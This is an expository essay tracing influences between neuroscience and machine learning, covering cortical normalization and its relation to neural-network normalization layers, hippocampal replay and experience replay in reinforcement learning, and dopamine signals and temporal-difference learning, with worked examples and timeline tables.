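This physiology entered machine learning through a program whose makers did not expect it to do well. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, wanted to show that a popular test, with photographs in 102 categories, was too easy. They built a crude model of the first visual area of the cortex. It normalized each pixel by its surroundings, applied 96 fixed filters, clipped the outputs to between 0 and 1, and then normalized each result by the 864 filter outputs around it. With 15 training images per category, a standard classifier using these outputs was right 61 per cent of the time, better than the best published systems. On a test with only cars and planes, the model's accuracy fell to chance once the objects varied enough in position, size and viewing angle.

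Jarrett's team named this model as an inspiration for the normalization in their own network, and found that normalization and rectification together mattered greatly for accuracy. AlexNet's version, local response normalization, works across feature maps. If $a_i$ is the output of map $i$ at some position in the image, the normalized output is

$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\left(2 + 0.0001 \sum_j a_j^2\right)^{0.75}}$$

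where the sum covers five adjacent maps at the same position. Krizhevsky and his co-authors chose the constants by trial on held-out images. The squares have to add up to 20,000 before they count as much as the 2, so the division mainly restrains very large outputs. It lowered AlexNet's error rate by 1.4 percentage points when the network had one guess per image, and by 1.2 points when it had five.

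The AlexNet paper calls the scheme a form of lateral inhibition "inspired by the type found in real neurons" and notes that it resembles Jarrett's. This is a good case of influence because the inventors stated their inspiration at the time and the idea can be traced through Jarrett's team and Pinto and colleagues. The scheme was short-lived. The order of feature maps is arbitrary, so a unit's "neighbours" have no particular relation to it, and in 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman reported that the scheme did not improve their deeper networks.

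### Batch and layer normalization

The method that displaced it was designed to address a problem in training. When backpropagation changes one layer, the inputs to every layer above it change too, and those layers have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this internal covariate shift and tried to reduce it. Their method takes each unit's totals across a mini-batch, the small group of examples that a network processes between weight changes. It subtracts the mean of those totals and divides by their standard deviation. Two learned numbers then rescale and shift the result, so the network can undo the operation where that helps.

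Batch normalization let a leading image classifier reach its previous accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. Later evidence weakened the original explanation, which was that the method speeds up training by reducing shifts in the inputs to each layer. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added noise to make those inputs shift, and batch normalization still sped up training.

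Ioffe and Szegedy cited a 2008 paper on divisive normalization by Siwei Lyu and Eero Simoncelli to explain why they chose a different method. This is the one documented link between batch normalization and the neuroscience model. They argued that dividing by the activity of other units on the same example discards information about how strong the activity was. In batch normalization, a unit's divisor doesn't depend on the other units in its layer. After training, fixed averages replace those of the mini-batch, which leaves a linear rescaling of each unit. Such a network bears only a slight resemblance to the cortex, because it has no counterpart to the suppression in the last row of the table above.

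Batch normalization does poorly when mini-batches are small, and it is awkward in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Hinton avoided both difficulties by taking the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over all the units in a layer, for one example at a time:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{s}$$

Totals of 6, 3 and 1 have a mean of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 2.05, so layer normalization turns them into 1.30, −0.16 and −1.14. Here the units affect one another, as they do in Heeger's model. But doubling all three totals doesn't change the result, whereas the constant in Heeger's model preserves some information about contrast. Ba and his co-authors presented their method as a transposed version of batch normalization, so its closer likeness to the cortex seems to have arisen independently.

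Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, showed how close the methods are mathematically. In their framework, each method subtracts a mean from the totals and divides the remainder $v_j$ by

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \text{mean of } v^2 \text{ over a pool}}$$

Batch normalization pools one unit's values across the mini-batch, and layer normalization pools the whole layer. Both set $\sigma$ to zero. Divisive normalization pools only nearby units and uses a $\sigma$ that the programmer tunes. Ren and colleagues found that it matched batch normalization in convolutional networks and beat it in recurrent ones. Adding $\sigma$, the constant from the neuroscience model, to layer normalization also improved its results considerably.

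That last experiment did transfer an idea from neuroscience, but it had little effect on common practice, where the constant is usually a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The shared formula came after batch and layer normalization, so it isn't evidence of where they originated. According to the 2018 Stanford HAI essay, the discovery of normalization in the cortex motivated various normalization stages in artificial networks. This is true of Jarrett's network and AlexNet, but the record does not support it for the normalization methods that later replaced the ones they used.

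### Rectification and normalization in transformers

Many language models have replaced plain rectification with smoother curves. One such curve, GELU, multiplies the total input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. An input of 3 gives almost exactly 3, but an input of −1 gives −0.16, whereas a firing rate cannot be negative. Designers adopted these curves because they performed slightly better.

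In normalization, practice has moved slightly closer to the cortex, apparently by accident. According to *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025), the most widely used methods are layer normalization and RMSNorm, which Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich introduced in 2019 to save computation. RMSNorm omits the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square:

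$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

For positive inputs, this is the square root of Heeger's formula, except for the size of the constant and a fixed scale factor. Totals of 6, 3 and 1 become 1.53, 0.77 and 0.26, which keeps their ratio the same.

It may be that transformers don't need the pool. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Jiachen Zhu, LeCun and colleagues started from the observation that layer normalization in trained transformers often maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve. They replaced every normalization layer with

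$$y = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. The formula treats each number separately and computes no averages. The resulting transformers performed as well as normalized ones or better, which led *SCALAR* (2025) to suggest that normalization may help mainly by squashing extreme values. Later that year *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reported that a similar curve, based on the cumulative normal distribution, outperformed layer normalization and RMSNorm on tasks that included image recognition and DNA modelling.

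The 1982 recordings made it implausible that a squashing curve acting on each unit alone explains how cortical neurons respond. If such a curve is enough for transformers, their normalization layers have less in common with the cortex than the similar formulas suggest.

### Dates for the two operations

| Event | Rectification | Lag from 1926 | Divisive normalization | Lag from 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
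| Finding | 1926, firing rate signals intensity | – | 1982, levelling off and suppression in visual cortex | – |
| Model | 1941, Householder | 15 years | 1992, Heeger | 10 years |
| First working use | 2009, Jarrett's team | 83 years | 2008, Pinto and colleagues | 26 years |
| Wide adoption | 2012, after AlexNet | 86 years | None that lasted | At least 44 years |

The starting date for rectification is debatable because a firing rate, by definition, cannot fall below zero. If we count from Fukushima's network instead, the lag is 40 years to the first working use and 43 to wide adoption. The lag for divisive normalization would be 33 years if batch normalization counted as its adoption, but the only basis for counting it is that the two methods are similar.

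## Hippocampal replay and experience replay

The lag between neuroscience and machine learning was much shorter for replay than for divisive normalization, if neuroscience came first at all. The best-known recordings of replay in the brain appeared three years after the experience replay algorithm.

In neuroscience, replay means that cells active during an experience fire again later in a similar pattern, usually during rest or sleep. In machine learning, experience replay means that a program stores records of its experiences and trains on them repeatedly. Hassabis and colleagues wrote in their 2017 review that theories about the brain's memory systems directly inspired the technique. This standard account implies a lag of about 20 years between recordings of replay in rats and a program that used the technique to learn to play video games.

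### Place cells in waking and sleep

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in each side of the brain that mammals need to form new memories of events. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in one area, called the cell's place field. Researchers can therefore compare place cell activity in a sleeping rat with where the rat was earlier.

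Pavlides and Winson (1989) recorded pairs of place cells with separate fields and let the rat spend time in only one of the two fields. During later sleep, the cell whose field the rat had visited fired faster and produced more bursts of closely spaced spikes. The other cell showed no such increase. This linked waking experience to activity in sleep, but the cell might have fired more because recent use had left it more excitable. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) pointed out that firing rates alone could not show whether the sleeping brain was recreating an experience. That would require evidence that cells fire in the same combinations as before.

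Few cells respond to any given place, so a handful of electrodes is very unlikely to pick up two that respond to the same one. Wilson and McNaughton recorded from 49, 74 and 69 cells at once in three rats. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of cells, and 74 cells make 2,701 pairs. They recorded each rat for about 20 minutes at a time, first while it slept, then while it looked for food, and then while it slept again. Two rats searched a square box for scattered food, and the third ran on a track with four arms.

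They sorted the pairs of cells by whether the two place fields overlapped, meaning their peaks were less than 16 centimetres apart. Across the three rats, 302 pairs overlapped and 2,097 did not. They then measured how often the two cells in a pair fired within a tenth of a second of each other. Overlapping pairs did so more often in the second sleep than in the first, but pairs with separate fields did not. The mean firing rates of the two groups were the same, so a general rise in excitability could not explain the difference. The effect faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, a rough estimate fitted to three points per rat.

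In the two rats with suitable recordings, the effect was strongest during ripples, brief bursts of synchronized firing that last less than a tenth of a second. Wilson and McNaughton suggested that the hippocampus plays back stored patterns during sleep and gradually transfers them to the neocortex, the main part of the cortex. Their data did not show that memory depends on this playback, or even that the cells fire in their original order. Evidence about order followed in 1996. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted ripples in sleeping rats, which then did worse at learning a maze.

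### A fast store that trains a slow one

David Marr suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus stores events quickly and passes them on during sleep. The best-known explanation of why the brain would copy a memory from one place to another is the theory of complementary learning systems, which Jay McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. Part of their argument came from artificial networks.

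In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used backpropagation to train a network on sums that included the number one, then on sums that included the number two. As it learned the new sums, it forgot the old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because both sets of facts depend on the same weights. McClelland and his co-authors later showed the same effect in a network trained on facts about plants and animals. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly, it lost much of what it had learned about other birds. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, the network learned it more slowly but retained what it had learned earlier.

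If the neocortex learns in a similar way, it needs small changes and mixed examples. But an animal often gets only one chance to learn something important. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the theory, in which the hippocampus and neocortex solve this problem by dividing the work. The hippocampus records each episode separately after one or a few exposures, while the neocortex slowly learns what many episodes have in common. Through replay, the hippocampus presents each episode to the neocortex many times, mixed with others.

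McClelland had worked with Rumelhart on the neural networks of the 1980s, and McNaughton had co-authored the 1994 recording study. The 1995 theory therefore combined physiology with a known failure of backpropagation, so some ideas were already moving from machine learning to neuroscience.

### How experience replay works

Suppose an agent learns a function $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the total future reward if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. With experience replay, it repeats these steps:

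1. Take an action, and store a record of the situation $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. If the memory is full, discard the oldest record.
2. Draw a small batch of records at random from the memory.
3. For each record, calculate a target from the reward and the best estimate for the next situation: $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
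4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce $(y - Q(s,a))^2$.

Random order matters because a network uses the same weights in many situations. As an extreme case, an agent might use a single number to estimate the reward for a step anywhere in a building. Every step in the west wing gives a reward of 0 and every step in the east wing gives 1, so the best single estimate is 0.5. Each sample moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that sample's reward. If the agent spends 50 steps in the west wing and then 50 in the east, the estimate drops almost to 0 and then climbs to 0.995, in effect losing what was learned in the west wing. In that order, 98 of the 99 successive pairs of samples come from the same wing. If the agent draws from the 100 stored steps at random, only about half of successive pairs do, and the estimate mostly stays between 0.3 and 0.7.

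Replay also gets more learning out of each step. Imagine a corridor of four squares, A to D, with a reward of 1 for leaving D through the exit. All values start at 0. Ignoring the discount, each step sets the value of a square to the reward plus the value of the next square. An agent that uses each step only once learns as follows:

| Values after | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
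| Second walk | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third walk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth walk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent without replay has to take 16 steps along the corridor before it learns that A leads to a reward. An agent with replay can walk the corridor once and then draw at random from its four stored records. On average it needs four draws to get C, four more to get B and another four to get A. Those 12 replayed updates and the four real ones add up to the same 16 updates, but the agent has walked only a quarter of the distance. Replaying the walk backwards, from C to B to A, takes only three updates instead of 12.

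### What Lin and Sutton gave as their reasons

Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced experience replay. In *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1991) presented it as one of three ways to speed up slow learning methods. In a fuller account, *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) argued that discarding an experience after one use is wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are costly. Repeating experiences also spreads credit for a reward back along the chain of actions more quickly.

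Lin tested experience replay in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells, where an agent had to collect 15 pieces of food, avoid four enemies and not run out of energy. After each game, the agent picked between 4 and 12 of its last 100 games at random, favouring recent ones, and replayed each from end to beginning. It learned much faster than an agent without replay, although the two performed about equally well by the end. Lin warned that replay could do harm if the rules of the environment changed, or if the agent trained too often on one lucky escape.

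Lin's 1992 paper doesn't mention the hippocampus in its text or reference list. It cites a book with "neuroscience" in the title, but the chapter Lin used is about learning to make sequences of decisions. He could have read Pavlides and Winson's paper, which was two years old when he first published. But his argument doesn't depend on it, since anyone who notices that a program discards useful data might think of keeping the data.

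Later accounts often give a reason for using experience replay that Lin did not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits him with replay and explains that random sampling breaks the correlation between successive updates. But Lin replayed whole games in reverse, so consecutive records stayed next to each other and his version could not have broken much of the correlation.

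In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when a rat pauses after running along a track, its place cells often replay the run in reverse. Lin had recommended reverse order for experience replay 14 years earlier, because it carries credit back from the reward efficiently.

Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, takes a related, model-based approach. Between real steps, a Dyna agent picks situations, uses its learned model to simulate what would happen, and learns from the simulated results as if they were real. Sutton based the theory on dynamic programming, a mathematical method that plans by calculating values step by step, and on earlier work on reinforcement learning and search. One forerunner he listed was his 1981 paper with Andrew Barto in the journal *Cognition and Brain Theory*. He therefore had ready access to ideas about animal learning, but he did not name place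 cells or sleep among his sources.

Lin compared experience replay with planning from a learned model and concluded that a store of past experiences is itself a kind of model. Replay worked better in his tests because a learned model could mislead the agent early on, while it was still inaccurate. The connection between replay and models became important later, when neuroscientists wanted to explain what replay in the brain is for.

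### The deep Q-network

Experience replay became famous through the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It outperformed all earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. Its replay memory held the last million frames, and each update used a random batch of 32 records from it.

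Mnih and colleagues used replay because it reuses each step of experience, breaks the correlation between successive samples, and prevents a feedback loop in which the agent's current behavior determines what it learns next. For example, an agent that currently prefers to move left mostly sees the left side of the screen, so its training data suddenly change when it switches to the right. They took replay from Lin, and the paper cites no neuroscience.

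A larger version, covering 49 games, appeared in *Nature* in 2015. It now described the same mechanism as biologically inspired, and cited the 1995 theory of complementary learning systems and a review of hippocampal replay alongside Lin. *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research blog post about that version, called replay "neurobiologically inspired" and compared it to the fast reactivation of recent experiences in the hippocampus during rest.

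Experience replay was important. Without it, but with everything else unchanged, the average score fell from about 317 to about 10 in Breakout and from about 1,089 to 373 in Space Invaders.

The stated inspiration may have changed because Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus as neuroscientists, became authors after the 2013 paper and added the comparison once the program worked. But Hassabis already ran the company in 2013, and could well have encouraged his colleagues to try replay because of what he knew about the brain. In that case neuroscience influenced the decision to revive the technique, although the technique itself still came from Lin. Machado's lecture slides, which set Lin's reasons beside those for DQN, describe the DQN team as having "resuscitated" the method.

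### From prioritized replay back to the brain

DQN drew all its records with equal probability, which wastes effort on events the agent already predicts well. The 2013 paper suggested favouring more instructive records and gave prioritized sweeping as an example, a 1993 method that orders planning updates by the size of the change each would make.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, worked this out. They ranked each record by the size of its temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent had predicted and the target it then calculated. If $p_i$ is that size plus a small constant, the probability of drawing record $i$ is

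$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every record is equally likely to be drawn. If one record has a priority of 1 and three others have 0.1, the first has a 25 per cent chance at $\alpha = 0$, 57 per cent at $\alpha = 0.6$, the value they used, and 77 per cent at $\alpha = 1$. Always choosing the record with the largest error would be simpler, but the agent would keep returning to a few records, including some whose errors are only noise. Oversampling records with large errors also distorts the averages that the network learns, so they gave frequently drawn records smaller updates.

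Schaul and colleagues found that prioritized replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. In their background section, they cited studies of rodents in which experiences with rewards or large errors seemed to be replayed more often. They also discussed prioritized sweeping there, a planning method they described as similar to their own. The rodent studies may have encouraged them, but they already had the idea from the planning literature, and the DQN team had pointed to it two years earlier.

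Prioritized experience replay also differs from replay in rats in how it treats good and bad surprises. *Learning offline* (2021), a review of replay in animals and machines, reports that rats replay more just after a reward than after its absence, which suggests a bias towards pleasant surprises. Prioritized replay ignores the sign of the prediction error, so it gives equal priority to good and bad surprises of the same size.

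In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw used reinforcement learning to explain such patterns. They treated each replayed memory as one step of planning, much as in Dyna, and asked which memory an ideal agent would choose next. Their answer was a product:

$$\text{priority} = \text{gain} \times \text{need}$$

Gain is the extra reward the agent can expect because the update improves its choice of action in that situation. Need is how often the agent expects to be in that situation, with later visits counting for less. A memory that would greatly improve behaviour in a place the animal will never visit again has a priority of zero.

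In the corridor, when the agent has just found the reward at the exit, an update is useful only next to a square whose value has already changed, so the useful order is D, C, B, A, which is reverse replay. When the agent is about to set off from A, need is highest for the squares just ahead of it, which favours forward replay. In recordings from rats, reverse replay is likewise common at the end of a run and forward replay is common before one. Under the model, good surprises might also matter more, because learning that a path is better than expected often changes what the animal does, whereas learning that a path it already avoids is worse than expected does not change its behaviour.

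Mattar and Daw's theory is a clear example of ideas moving from machine learning to neuroscience. It explains when replay would be useful, but not how a hippocampus could calculate gain and need. Calculating gain exactly would require the agent to know the result of an update before making it.

This neuroscience work then influenced machine learning in turn. *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021) cites it as its inspiration and adds need to the error-based ranking, so a surprising record gets low priority if the agent is unlikely to face that situation again. It estimates need with the successor representation, a running prediction of which situations will follow the current one. *Revisiting Prioritized Experience Replay* (2021), which analyses how much value a replayed record adds, also cites Mattar and Daw.

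### Replay in language models

Replay remains a standard part of reinforcement learning methods that can learn from old data. It also helps with catastrophic forgetting in language models, where developers usually mix some of the old text into the new text when they train an existing model further. In 2025 Istabrak Abbes and colleagues trained models on one language after another, using 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) per language, and found that replay reduced forgetting. Replaying a small share of old text was a better use of computing power than making the model bigger, but replaying a large share was not.

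This is close to McClelland's experiment with the penguin, though it has no fast store in the biological sense. The old text is stored unchanged on disk, and the developers decide what to mix in. Other methods avoid storing old data. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, makes weights that mattered for earlier tasks harder to change.

Zador and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that current systems still lack what the 1995 theory describes. A language model can look up documents or keep a long conversation in its working context, but neither changes its weights, and further training tends to degrade what it learned earlier. They regard replay between a fast and a slow learner as a solution. Parts of this solution already exist in software, since a searchable archive can record an event after one exposure. Deployed models still lack a reliable way to keep learning from such an archive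 without supervision.

### Which lag, if any

| From | To | Years | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlides and Winson, 1989 | Lin, 1991 | 2 | None |
| Wilson and McNaughton, 1994 | Lin, 1991 | −3 | Ruled out by the dates |
| Complementary learning systems, 1995 | DQN, 2013 | 18 | Cited only from 2015; Lin supplied the method |
| Lin, 1991 | DQN, 2013 | 22 | Strong, but within machine learning |
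| Mattar and Daw, 2018 | Replay ranked by need, 2021 | 3 | Stated at the time |

The standard story does not support a lag from neuroscience to machine learning. Lin seems to have invented experience replay independently of neuroscience, which, at most, may have contributed to the decision to use it in DQN. The three-year lag at the bottom of the table is well documented, but it ends with an experimental method rather than wide adoption.

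Lin's algorithm was in print throughout the 22 years before DQN, so this lag needs a different explanation. According to Mnih and colleagues, a neural network's early success at backgammon was not repeated in chess or Go, and theorists showed that combining such networks with Q-learning could make the estimates diverge. Most researchers therefore moved to linear methods, which they could prove would converge. Lin's agent also relied on hand-designed inputs, and each of his experiments took two days on a workstation. DQN used a convolutional network that learned from raw images, and it ran convolutions on graphics cards with code from AlexNet.

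## Dopamine and temporal-difference learning, where machine learning came first

DQN learns by reducing its temporal-difference errors, and dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to signal errors of the same kind. The algorithm came first, drawing on psychologists' experiments on animal behaviour, and neuroscientists later used it to explain their recordings.

### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

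Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to expect food after a buzzer, and they began to salivate as soon as they heard it. In 1969 Leon Kamin described blocking, an effect that contradicts the simplest explanation of this learning, which is that animals link events that occur together. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. A sound then accompanies the light on every trial, and the food still arrives. The rat still expects food when it sees the light but learns nothing about the sound, although sound and food have occurred together many times.

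In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only to the extent that an outcome surprises them. Let $\lambda$ be the amount of food and $V_i$ the amount that cue $i$ predicts. After each trial, the prediction from every cue that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha\Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and the sum covers all the cues on that trial. If the food counts as 1 and the light already predicts 1, the error is 0 and the sound gains nothing. If the light and the sound had appeared together from the start, they would have shared the prediction and ended up at 0.5 each.

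Widrow and Hoff had used essentially the same rule to train ADALINE in 1960, as Sutton and Barto pointed out in 1981. Engineers had it 12 years before the psychologists, who seem to have reached it independently.

### From trials to moments

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it doesn't represent when the food will come. It also fails to explain second-order conditioning. A dog that has learned to expect food after a buzzer will start to respond to a light that comes before the buzzer, even if no food follows on those trials. The rule predicts that the dog won't learn to respond to the light, because the amount of food is zero.

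Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with both problems by updating the prediction at every moment. If the agent's estimates of value are right, the value now should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The TD error is the amount by which they differ:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value of the current situation $s_t$, $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent adds a fraction of the error to $V(s_t)$. It can learn from a change in its own prediction without waiting for the final outcome. In second-order conditioning, the buzzer's value takes the place of the missing food.

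An example trial has three moments: a light comes on, there is a pause, and a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value just before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the pause | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
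| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 11, without juice | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

On the first trial the agent doesn't expect the juice at all, and the resulting error of 1 raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial the value jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the pause begins, and half of that error is added to the light's value. The errors in each of the first five rows add up to 1, so the error moves to an earlier moment instead of disappearing. By the tenth trial nearly all of it occurs at the light, the only event that the agent can't predict. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is −1.

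### What the conditioning experiments contributed

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) wrote in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that data on animal behaviour originally inspired the TD algorithm. Gershman accepts this only in a fairly weak sense. He compares Sutton and Barto's first major paper on conditioning, published in 1981, with their 1990 book chapter on the same subject. Both relied on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used TD learning. He argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto would have found the algorithm by 1981. In the years between, they slowly worked out what problem a reward-learning system has to solve, and the solution then gave them a better model of conditioning.

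The comparison shows that the experiments were not enough to produce the algorithm, but Sutton may still have needed them, since they could have posed a problem that took him years to solve. He also had a source in computing, Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, which adjusted its evaluation of a position using its evaluation of later ones. Sutton's 1988 paper gave a theory for methods of that kind.

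Gershman's claim is better supported when it comes to biology. Sutton and Barto followed neuroscience, including Eric Kandel's studies of how animals stop responding to repeated stimuli, and considered whether neurons could carry out their rules. But the recordings that made TD learning famous among neuroscientists did not yet exist. The algorithm came 19 years after Kamin's 1969 report, but that was a psychology finding rather than a neuroscience one.

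### Recording from dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons are a small group of midbrain cells whose axons reach much of the brain, including the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex and helps to select actions. By the 1980s several kinds of evidence connected these neurons with reward. Rats, for instance, will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, and often prefer this to food or sex. But nobody knew what information the neurons' activity carried.

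Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski summarise the results in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (1996). In one experiment, published in 1990, a monkey reached into a box whose contents it couldn't see. More than 80 per cent of the neurons fired a burst when the monkey's fingers touched a piece of apple, but did not respond to an empty box or a bare wire. When the opening of the box's door signalled that food was available, 77 per cent fired when the door opened and no longer responded to the food.

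In other experiments, a light signaled the monkey to press a lever, and juice came half a second after a correct press. Early in training, the neurons fired when the juice came. After training, they fired when the light came on, and the juice caused no significant change in firing. When a monkey that was still learning such a task pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, a neuron's firing fell at the time the juice would have come. No outside event marked that moment, so the drop must have reflected an expectation about timing.

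Two further tasks showed that the neurons do not respond to everything that predicts reward. In both, an instruction light showed which lever to press, and a trigger light later signaled the monkey to move. The neurons did not respond to the trigger when it always came exactly one second after the instruction, but they did when the delay varied between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. The trigger predicted juice equally well in both tasks, but the monkey could predict the trigger's timing only in the first.

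### The match with the algorithm

Montague and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast a TD error. In their model, a dopamine neuron adds two signals, one about reward and one about the change in predicted reward from one moment to the next. Apart from discounting, the sum is Sutton's formula. Firing above the normal rate represents a positive error, and firing below it represents a negative one.

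Schultz and colleagues compared the theory with three recordings. Unexpected juice produced a burst of firing, as on trial 1 in the table above. After training, the light produced a burst and the expected juice did not, as on trial 10. When the juice did not arrive, firing dropped at the time it was due, as on trial 11. The Rescorla-Wagner rule could have explained the responses at the time of the juice, but explaining the burst at the light required a theory that distinguishes moments within a trial.

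The fit had a weak point in how the model represented time. For the light to predict juice at a particular moment, the model needed a separate weight for each interval after the light, and Schultz and colleagues conceded that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this. They also reported that juice caused a burst when it arrived half a second early or late, but that activity dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. The simplest form of the model produces a dip in both cases, because an early reward doesn't cancel the prediction for the usual moment.

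The influence is unusually well documented. Dayan had published mathematical work on TD learning in 1992, and both papers cite Sutton and Barto. Recognition took longer. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013), Montague recalled that the 1996 paper was rejected seven times before it was published.

The reverse lag, from Sutton's algorithm in 1988 to the full model of dopamine in 1996, is eight years, or four if measured to a 1992 conference abstract in which the same group outlined the idea. Engineers used TD learning without waiting for confirmation from neuroscience. Gerald Tesauro had trained a strong backgammon program with it by 1992.

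### Distributional reinforcement learning

Standard TD learning predicts the average reward. An average of 5 could mean a guaranteed 5 or an even chance of 0 or 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind published a method that learns the distribution of possible rewards, building on work such as a 2010 paper by Tetsuro Morimura and colleagues. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) reports that distributional methods can improve the performance of deep-learning systems by a factor of two or more.

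One version needs only a small change to TD learning. The agent keeps many predictions, and each has its own learning rates for positive errors, $\alpha_i^+$, and negative errors, $\alpha_i^-$:

$$\Delta V_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_i^+\, \delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0 \\ \alpha_i^-\, \delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A prediction with equal learning rates for positive and negative errors settles at 5. If the rate is four times as high for positive errors, the prediction settles at 8, where upward updates of 4 × 2 balance downward updates of 1 × 8. The opposite weighting gives 2. A reward of 5 then produces errors of 0, −3 and +3, so the same reward is lower than one prediction and higher than another.

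Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) explain in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that they asked whether the brain also uses the method because it had succeeded in artificial networks. They worked with a laboratory at Harvard that had recorded dopamine neurons in mice and first reported the data in 2015. In one task, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. For each of 40 cells, Dabney and colleagues estimated the reversal point, the drop size at which the cell's response changes from below its normal firing rate to above it. If all the cells used a single average prediction, they should share a reversal point.

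A drop of 5 microlitres significantly raised firing in 13 dopamine cells and lowered it in 10. Measurement noise couldn't explain the difference, because reversal points estimated from half of the trials predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58. In another task, different smells signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic in their response to the 50 per cent smell and 9 were significantly pessimistic, whereas about 3 in total would be expected by chance.

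The variation among cells might have many causes, so the more telling test was whether it followed the pattern the distributional model predicts. In that model, a cell that responds more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones should also have a higher reversal point, which corresponds to a larger predicted reward. The recordings showed a strong correlation between the two. Dabney and colleagues used the reversal points and slopes to reconstruct a distribution of rewards close to the real one, including several of its peaks.

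Most of the mice had too few recorded cells to analyze separately, but the main results also held in the mouse with the most. Dabney and colleagues considered several more elaborate single-value models. Some could reproduce the variety of reversal points, but other parts of the data contradicted them. The reverse lag was three years, from 2017 to 2020.

### Looking back from the reward

The strongest challenge to the TD theory of dopamine comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause. For example, food might follow every buzzer, while a buzzer precedes only half of the food. Their algorithm starts with how often a buzzer precedes food, compares that with chance, and converts the result into a prediction. In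 their theory, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

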